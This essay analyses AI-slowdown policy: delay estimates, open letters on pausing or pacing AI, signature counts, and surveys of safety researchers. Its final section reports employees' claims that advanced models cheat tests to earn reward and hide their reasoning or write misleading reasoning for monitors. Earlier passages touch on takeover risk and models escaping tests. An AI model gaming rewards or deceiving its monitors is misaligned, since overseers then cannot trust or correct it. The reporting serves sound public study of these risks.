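The delays are modest because research continues during the wait. Staff keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, and Gould and Bostock point out that it is only slightly behind the new one. The total delay can still exceed a single waiting period, because the wait applies to each new model in turn.

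Lifland estimated that delaying one pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by six weeks would slow progress by only two or three days. The delay is a visible sacrifice for the company, but its researchers can spend those six weeks finding better algorithms.

In the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls this generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might use a series of small upgrades without waiting. The figures are also medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

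A compute cap might cause a longer delay. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their 15% cap, also starting in January 2027, would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a longer-lasting system. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge a cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

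### How far to trust the delay estimates

The AI Futures Project's model had recently made a large error. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The project calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged the error and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. The project now expects full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down.

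Changing one assumption can also shift a model's dates more than the policies do. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at a large scale. The other is knowing whether a better test score means that an AI model is more useful, which is harder for AI to learn because feedback is slow and unreliable. If AI learns both equally fast, the model predicts that nearly all office work will be automated in June 2027. If it learns the second at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is at least four times the delay from Amodei's longer waiting period.

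The delay estimates still have some use. An error about when takeoff begins would affect the forecasts both with and without a waiting period, so the difference between them may be more reliable than either date. But that difference still depends on how much AI speeds up research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that better software alone cannot set off runaway progress. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. Under its assumptions, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubled every six months would double every twelve. If that is right, limits on computing power would account for most of the slowdown, and a waiting period would matter less.

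All these estimates also assume that developers obey, but the payoff table shows why a developer might be tempted to cheat. A company could break a waiting period by running the new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must therefore check how a company uses its computing power, even if the rule doesn't mention computing power.

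Delay also matters only if it makes AI safer, and some of the same benefit might be available without delaying progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed. If the developer in the model moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and leaves capabilities research unchanged, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

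Larsen and Dean would move much of the computing power the other way, from capabilities research to customers. Gan's result is more attractive to anyone who wants safety without a slowdown, but it relies on assumptions about how much extra computing power improves safety. If safety research is short of good ideas or of time to test them, taking chips from customers will achieve less. Gan's model also has only one developer. A real developer would lose revenue by serving fewer customers, and rivals that gained this revenue could use it to race.

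## What open letters show, and the words "pause" and "pacing"

In race models, each developer is a single player, but these companies employ thousands of people who do not all want the same thing. Open letters are one of the few public signs of what these employees want. Four texts from 2023 to 2026 are especially useful because many of the same people could have signed more than one.

### What the signers asked for

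The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that every important developer join and that outsiders be able to verify the pause. If companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter said governments should impose a pause. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

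The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign. Sam Altman complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Yudkowsky thought the letter did not go far enough and wanted an indefinite pause.

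Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action. In *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted experts who took these risks seriously to know how many others did too.

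This time the heads of the leading companies signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Microsoft executives, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Gates, who had turned down the pause letter, also signed. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

The Future of Life Institute launched the third text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. It does not specify who should impose the prohibition.

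Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed the open letter on superintelligence, as did the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. The Stephen's Lighthouse article *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development* noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had not signed, but one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, had.

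Employees of frontier developers published the fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if necessary. The signatories include Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment.

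Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that xAI was the only big developer conspicuously missing.

| Date | Request | Addressed to | Organiser | Heads of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
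| March 2023 | Six-month halt to training above GPT-4 | Developers, then governments | Future of Life Institute | Those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign |
| May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Center for AI Safety | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody in particular | Future of Life Institute | No head of a US frontier developer signed |
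| July 2026 | Develop tools for pacing | US government | Company employees, with OpenAI's help on the wording | Amodei signed |

### Whether the 2025 statement separated two camps

Tegmark's evidence for his Camp A and Camp B was that only some of the people who signed the May 2023 statement on extinction also signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The best-known signatories fit this split, as Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both statements, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the first.

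But the March 2023 letter had already produced much the same division. The heads of the biggest companies declined to pause in March and agreed in May that AI might cause extinction. So the people who signed the extinction statement already disagreed about whether to stop when they signed it, and the organisers had chosen a sentence that did not raise the question. Tegmark may be right that the field has become more divided, but the signatures are not evidence of it.

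He also claims that the 2025 statement sorted people by whether they thought developers should race to superintelligence. People's reasons for not signing can help test this. Boaz Barak, the OpenAI employee who told colleagues they could sign without harm, explained his own refusal under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*. He found the statement vague and hard to put into practice. He wrote that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. He expected laws based on such a text to turn out badly.

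Another commenter had signed the 2023 statement and would happily have signed the 2025 one if safety had been its only condition. This person objected to requiring public support, because people had also opposed smallpox vaccination and seatbelt laws. Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, reports that Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Ball objected to the 2025 statement's demand for proof of safety first, because he could not see how existing research could continue under it.

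None of these people made the argument Tegmark uses to define Camp A, that superintelligence is inevitable and their own side should therefore build it first. They may have had less respectable reasons they did not mention. But Barak's objection is reasonable, and someone who hates the race could share it.

Tegmark answered the complaint about vagueness by arguing that campaigners had been right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". He said lawyers could settle the details once there was political support. Scott Alexander likewise defended vague statements of values because they establish that many people care, and somebody can then propose specific plans. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. This seems right, since an inspector can find out a worker's age, but nobody can yet say which training run would produce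 a superintelligence.

At least one person at a top AI company was too afraid to sign. Tegmark invited others in that position to email him a promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did. The offer was sensible, because the first person to sign takes most of the risk. That risk also means company names were absent in 2025 partly because employees were waiting for each other, though nobody knows how many were.

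Barak, Ball and Amodei all signed the 2026 statement, as did Gao, who had also signed the 2025 one. The 2026 text is hardly more precise than the one Barak had called vague, since nobody has defined the "frontier of automated AI development" either. The vagueness matters less here because Barak was asking the government to develop tools, which could include working out the definitions, and not to prohibit anything.

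The 2025 statement therefore separated people by their willingness to back a prohibition. Nine months later, many who had declined to sign it were prepared to state publicly that competition was stopping their companies from slowing down, and that they wanted a way out. We can't tell from the signatures which of them were reluctant to race, because someone determined to race could also have signed the later statement, since tools for later use place no burden on a company today.

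### How "pause" became a radical word

The March 2023 letter was narrower than its reputation. It called for a pause only on the race to ever-larger models, not on AI development in general. Within days, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had to repeat this, explaining that the pause would cover models larger than GPT-4 and would not affect other research or products already on the market.

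Critics mostly argued against something broader than the letter proposed. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* quotes Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, responding to talk of pulling the plug by saying she was not sure there was a single plug. Daniel Castro, of an industry-funded think tank, said that "hitting pause" would give China an advantage. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, thought a moratorium would be impossible without government intervention, which he considered terrible policy. The linguist Emily Bender objected for a different reason, calling the letter "dripping with #AIHype" because she thought it exaggerated what language models could do.

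Opponents of AI safety then applied the word "pause" to people who had never used it. Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it was deeply flawed, though he was glad at the time that somebody had written it. By 2025 he thought he had been wrong to be glad. He wrote that opponents had spent years using the letter to claim that anyone who worried about advanced AI must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which was usually false. He also thought the letter had weakened the extinction statement that followed.

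This is one writer's impression, but the reception of the 2025 statement supports it. Signers asked for a ban on superintelligence, which nobody had yet built, and ordinary AI development could have continued. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* still identified the organisers by their letter from two and a half years earlier. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the new text a "Stop AI" letter.

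Some signers played down the request. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That description is generous, since the text's first sentence calls for a prohibition.

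### Anthropic's call for the option to pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer, used the word "pause" in *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how much of the company's work its models now do and warn that a model might eventually build its own successor. They think the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that alignment research and the rest of society can keep up.

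Favaro and Clark attached demanding conditions to a pause. Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. If such verification were possible, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause whenever the other leading developers verifiably did so. A company could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this would accomplish much less, because it would only change which company was in front.

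The main difficulty with a pause is verifying that developers comply. Favaro and Clark conclude that this is harder than verifying arms control, because a developer can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each developer is tempted to cheat, since one that secretly continued might take the lead. Countries have managed to verify other agreements, such as the treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but they took decades to build the necessary trust and equipment.

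Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The 2023 letter is weak by this standard. The pause would have begun at once and lasted at least six months, but nobody had the job of deciding whether it was safe to resume. Anthropic did not answer these questions either, but promised research and conversations with policymakers and other companies.

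Several news outlets ignored the conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development", and the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) treated the post as a return to the 2023 letter. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* more accurately reported that Anthropic wanted frontier companies to be ready to slow down.

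OpenAI did not back Anthropic's proposal. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The two positions were compatible, because Anthropic was not proposing that companies act alone. But staff from both companies did not sign a common text until eight weeks later, and that text left out the word "pause".

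### Why the employees wrote "pace"

Pausing means stopping, but pacing can mean going at any speed, so someone who wants a halt and someone who wants a slight delay can both ask for tools to pace AI. The rest of the 2026 statement also leaves room for both positions. The signers write that society "may need the option to buy time", but they name no date, trigger or length for a slowdown and no rule for their employers to follow. They mention only work "already underway" to monitor new models, which Mowshowitz reads as an attempt to make the request attractive to the White House.

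Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. She quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support.

Nate Soares went through the statement clause by clause and found most of it too soft. The signers begin by saying that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares thought this was an odd way to describe experts disagreeing over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

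Soares thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape a test and hack another company, while many signers privately meant machines that replace humanity. Those readers might conclude that better security would be enough. He wanted the signers to write that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", and he called "pace" a weasel word. He was still glad the statement existed, and particularly liked its frankness about automated research.

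Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's version of that sentence, but he thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He believed the authors had deliberately made the phrase about emerging risks ambiguous, and were right to. He thought the statement was as candid as it could be without losing important names, and that "pace" was a strong choice because it distinguished the request from earlier demands for a pause or a shutdown. People could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to act had come.

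The signers' personal comments suggest that Mowshowitz was right about the signatures. Vie McCoy of OpenAI was proud to sign but does not favour stopping, and promised to fight any pause that lasted forever. Her colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". They probably would not both have signed Soares's version.

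Soares has a point about readers, though. The authors had accepted a weaker text partly to keep opponents from misreading it, but some did anyway. Mowshowitz observed that many opponents began by ignoring the difference between preparing for a slowdown and demanding one. The policy researcher Tim Fist also pointed out that the statement neither specified what form an intervention should take nor included the evidence that might convince lawmakers.

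Leahy and Alfour complained in 2023 that people who privately wanted a halt publicly asked only for what seemed feasible. The 2026 statement partly addresses this complaint, because signers could add comments saying more, and some did. Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But most people will see only the statement and the number of signatures, not the comments.

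### Pacing without pausing

Amodei took the petition's phrase for the title of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had published in June, which said that the world would be better off having the option to pause and that the company expected to pause if its rivals did. Perhaps Amodei was rejecting only a halt that began now or never ended, and would still accept a short one that everybody could verify. That would fit one of his main reasons, the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first, because they could not do so if they had verifiably stopped too. His other main reason, the benefits of AI, counts against any pause, but only weakly against a brief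 one.

A company pausing by itself seems to attract much less controversy. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and soon afterwards told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He used "pace", a weaker word than "pause", when describing what the world might do later rather than what OpenAI had already done.

The words "pause" and "pacing" are not a good guide to how much a proposal would restrict developers. The 2023 letter would have stopped only the largest training runs, once, for six months. A permanent cap on the computing power that a developer may use for research counts as pacing, yet it could delay AI for longer. In 2026, employees became able to ask publicly for restraint without joining the side that had spent three years campaigning under the word "pause". For people who cared about their standing at work, that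 probably mattered more than any difference in policy.

### How many employees signed

On the evening the statement appeared, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from each company with the size of its workforce on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
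| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

LinkedIn is a poor measure of how many people a company employs, because it includes people who have left and not updated their profiles, and misses staff who have no profile. Trask also counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which would count some people twice, such as a signer listed as a research engineer at "Google DeepMind, Google".

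The figure for Google has a worse problem, because the signatures and the headcount cover different groups. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that number must cover only part of the company, probably DeepMind and some related teams. The signatures come from all over Google and include at least one from an executive in its cloud business. The true share may well be lower than 1.9% for DeepMind alone, and it is certainly lower for Google as a whole.

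Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more certain. If the figure for Anthropic is right, OpenAI would need fewer than about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn number, to have as high a share. An error that large seems unlikely. The reason for Anthropic's higher share is much less clear. Its staff may worry more, since the company recruits people who care about safety. They may also have found it easier to sign beneath their own chief executive's name, or have heard about the statement earlier from friends.

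The 96% of employees who had not signed when Trask counted on the first day did not necessarily disagree with the statement. Some had probably not heard of it, and the total had grown to 1,224 signatures by the time Mowshowitz wrote about it. Mowshowitz adds that far more than 4% of the most prominent people at these companies signed, and thinks the organisers concentrated on them.

The overall share also combines very different jobs. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the same day, includes a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta, as well as hundreds of engineers and researchers. Finding out whether the people closest to the models are the most worried would require separate rates for research staff, which can't be calculated from the list because many signers gave no job title.

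That copy also shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though the request was moderate and two of the largest employers had endorsed it. Some may have wanted only to avoid attention online. But more would presumably have wanted anonymity for the 2025 prohibition, which no head of a US frontier developer had signed. These figures make Tegmark's anecdote about the frightened employee more believable.

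### What a signature can and cannot reveal

A signature is stronger evidence of a person's convictions when signing is risky. Gao risked more by signing the 2025 statement, which his company's leaders had not signed, than an Anthropic employee did by agreeing with Amodei in 2026. The hundreds of names from Anthropic are good evidence that concern about automated research is respectable there, but weak evidence that its staff would defy the company over it.

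The number of signatures on a large public statement measures how far the campaign reached, but it can't be used to estimate how many people agree, because no fixed group of people was asked to sign. The 2025 statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz first wrote about it and more than 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The statement's own website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while the institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015.

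Signing a statement does not commit anyone to acting on it. Musk signed the call for a pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement on extinction and went on building more capable models. The statement contained no promises for them to break, and each could argue that his company was the best hope of reducing the risk.

Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether open letters change anything. One argued that employees have power mainly over their own managers, as when OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023. The 2026 signers were instead trying to change the policy of a government that dislikes giving international bodies control over important technology. The reader compared them to the physicists who had little political influence when they opposed nuclear weapons, even though they had built the bomb.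 Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such statements are extremely useful because officials know they cannot judge the technology themselves, and a credible public statement helps them justify acting.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would also like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Signers could press for this at work, and it would be easier to check than their opinions. Organisers of a future letter could also list several demands, from research on verification to an immediate halt, and let each employee mark the strongest one they support. McCoy and Carroll would then no longer count as the same kind of supporter. If the organisers published only the totals for each company, frightened employees could answer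 honestly.

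## Surveys, interviews and network studies of safety researchers

A survey can count people who disagree with a position, whom an open letter leaves out, but only if the surveyors know whom to ask. Nobody has a list of AI safety researchers, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that there is no consensus on which research belongs to the field. Surveyors have therefore relied on people who answered a forum post or accepted an invitation.

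### Support for slowing down

Early in 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, asked about 125 alignment researchers whether they agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". More than 60% agreed (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). At least one person each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part, as did people from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR.

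The statement combines two demands that people in the field usually treat separately, since someone can want a dramatic slowdown but oppose a halt. Berg told one reader that this did not matter because the aim was to learn whether researchers found the current speed acceptable. That is a fair answer, but it means the 60% can't be read as support for a pause. Some of the 60% would probably now say they favour pacing.

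The sample is also a little odd. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through a LessWrong post and promised to give $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible respondent. It made 93 donations, totalling $3,720, and 37 of them went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money. One respondent said they took the survey for that donation and were unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher.

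The same respondent found in the public data that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported slowing down, compared with about 75% of those who had not. Berg's team replied that only seven of the 124 respondents were involved with AI Safety Camp and that around 80% had funding for their alignment work. Newcomers therefore probably raised the overall figure, but too few respondents were involved with AI Safety Camp for it to be the cause. The percentages imply that about half the sample had published, and in a group that small, 55% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

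Most respondents disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also make AI more capable, a result that bears more directly on working inside the companies. They also rejected the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Since more than 60% wanted AI development to slow down, some respondents, and probably many, must have wanted a slowdown without objecting to alignment work that might advance capabilities. Critics of the companies often treat those views as contradictory.

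Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what the rest of the field thought. Respondents wrongly expected their colleagues to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible, so they overestimated the field's division, at least on this question.

These answers are more than two and a half years old. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, and they answered long before AI models were doing much of the developers' own research. Support for slowing down may well have grown since then, but it would take a new survey to confirm this.

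### Whether to take a job at a developer

The Effective Altruism Forum poll in which 60% of 39 voters wanted some kind of pause or a permanent ban also had a question about personal conduct. Voters placed themselves on a scale from accepting a job making AI more capable at a less safe company to accepting only work or donations aimed at a pause. Of the 27 who answered, 67% to 74% thought it was acceptable to work for an AI company in some role (the figure is a range because some people voted between two options). About half of these would accept capabilities work, and the others only safety work.

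A few people must have wanted a pause and also approved of jobs at the companies, unless the two questions attracted quite different voters. This is weak evidence because the voters were few and self-selected. Also, one question was about the best policy and the other about what is permissible for a person to do, and someone can think a job is permissible but a poor way to make AI safe.

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a much bigger survey of effective altruists, from 2024, with about 1,850 respondents, but that survey was about which causes they considered most important. A single question about working for frontier developers in a survey of that size would be more informative than the whole forum poll.

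### What leaders in the field would spend more on

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, respondents favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen areas, chosen by 15%.

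The question was about additional resources, so this result does not necessarily mean that respondents favor outside pressure over research inside the companies. Someone who considers technical research essential may think it already gets enough. "Corporate advocacy" could also mean anything from a friendly meeting to a boycott. Another question, about which risks deserved more attention, did not offer a slowdown or pause as a category. One respondent complained about the omission and would have given that category "much more".

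The organisers had invited people who were already worried about existential risk, but some readers thought the selection was even narrower. One estimated that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking in the field. Another named five groups that were missing or underrepresented: the circles around MIRI, PauseAI and Anthropic, academic machine learning researchers, and people who study the social and political side of safety. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. Including the invited group, people who know the field well were dividing it into at least six groups.

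### AI researchers in general, and the public

Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people but include few who work on safety. This seriously limits *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most with papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had been on the same fellowship in Cambridge. The averages reported for safety researchers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

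Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

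A difference as large as the one in the first row can show up even among seven people. The last row is more surprising: industry staff disagreed most with the claim that safety work wastes time. Field also asked when people should build AGI, and most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon".

Field concludes that experts fall into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. This conclusion rests on correlations between answers. For example, people who think the risks are overstated also tend to think we can always switch an AI off. But the same correlations would appear if concern rose smoothly across the sample. To establish two clusters, Field would need to show that few people are in the middle.

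Answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.19. If half the sample had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, it would have been 2, so the sample was not split between the two extremes. There could still be two milder groups, because a sample divided evenly between "agree" and "disagree" would have a standard deviation of 1.

Field's two clusters separate people who worry about losing control of AI from people who do not. Advocates of working inside the companies and advocates of outside regulation mostly belong to the worried group, so the clusters would not explain their disagreement even if the evidence for them were perfect.

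Safety researchers who want AI to advance more slowly are not unusual in this, since most US adults also think it is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February 2026, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The 63% is similar to AE Studio's figure, but Pew asked only about the pace and not about any remedy.

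### Seventeen interviews about strategy and mistakes

Interviews can show why people hold their opinions, though only for a few people. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean of FAR AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, interviewed 17 people in the field and asked, among other things, what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports that five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was probably a bad thing, because concern about safety had helped to found companies that now race each other. Three complained that the movement was too close to these companies. They worried that safety staff might want their employer to win the race, and that contracts limit what staff can say, in some cases for life.

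Others named mistakes on the campaigning side. Three thought it was bad to advocate a pause, and one supported a pause. Four said that some people in the movement pushed views that were too extreme or strange, with PauseAI's protests given as one example. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, criticised the company Conjecture for opposing sensible policies because they did not go far enough. He meant the developers' own safety policies, which Conjecture's head, Connor Leahy, was attacking at the time. David Krueger, an academic, thought the movement was too timid and that talking plainly about AI taking over gets people's attention.

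These counts are minimums. McLean did not raise every subject with every person, so "three thought it was bad to advocate a pause" does not mean that the other fourteen disagreed. He also calls the sample unrepresentative. He chose people partly for their variety and partly because they were easy to find. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the study discusses whether to have a halt without hearing from its best-known advocates. One respondent, Adam Gleave, heads FAR AI.

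Several interviewees are hard to place in either camp. Alex Turner would prefer slower AI development but opposes proposals for a pause because he considers the fears behind them baseless. Ben Cottier wanted to gain time for alignment research but warned that regulation could slow careful countries and let a reckless one reach AGI first. Daniel Filan was uneasy that the field had produced the three main AI companies and, like Scott Alexander, compared them to oil companies. But he thought the field needed some balance of inside and outside work and found it hard to say which was more effective.

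Seven respondents emphasised regulation and eight emphasised technical solutions when asked how the movement might prevent a catastrophe. Two said they were not enthusiastic about regulation. The rule respondents suggested most often was to require safety testing before a company deploys a model, which many companies already supported in principle. This evidence, which predates most AI laws, suggests that the field was more divided about pauses and about the companies than about whether governments should act.

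### Company researchers and academics

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier developers and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

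Researchers at AI developers tended to take the most dramatic forecasts more seriously than researchers elsewhere. There are at least two possible explanations. Company researchers had access to stronger models and had used them in their own work, but they had also chosen to join companies that expect to build superintelligence. Progress accelerated sharply in 2026, which favours the first explanation.

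On policy, the interviewed researchers were split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that developers must not cross, but almost all favoured measures to make developers more transparent. That matches the order in which policies have arrived, with disclosure laws well ahead of powers to block a model. It would be useful to know whether company staff were the ones who opposed red lines.

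Field and colleagues studied leading AI researchers, not safety researchers in particular. Several sources that seem to confirm each other may also partly reflect the views of the same few people. Krueger, who helped write the Field study, was one of McLean's 17 respondents, and Field also ran the survey of 111 experts. McLean's respondents also included Holly Elmore, Nora Belrose and Richard Ngo, who had all argued publicly about pausing in 2023.

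### What employees told Axios in November 2026

The most recent evidence from inside the companies is an Axios article published on 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

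They gave two main technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Second, researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before it answered, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

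Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several said executives didn't understand how serious the risks were, and some feared they would put profits first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

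Anthropic's reply points to a gap in the employees' reported position. Someone who thinks a model is unsafe to release may still be happy for the company to use it to build the next one, which is what advocates of embedded evaluators and waiting periods fear. Doubts about release are therefore weaker support for outside limits than the headline suggests. The employees who want training to stop, however, agree with PauseAI about the immediate step, though they work for the companies it protests against.

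The report can't show how many employees hold each view. Its two dozen sources would be far less than 1% of the two companies' combined workforce even if they all worked there, and alarmed people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But even without a representative sample, the report shows that the argument about stopping, which outsiders often picture as an argument with the companies, was also taking place inside them. Neither company denied this in its reply.

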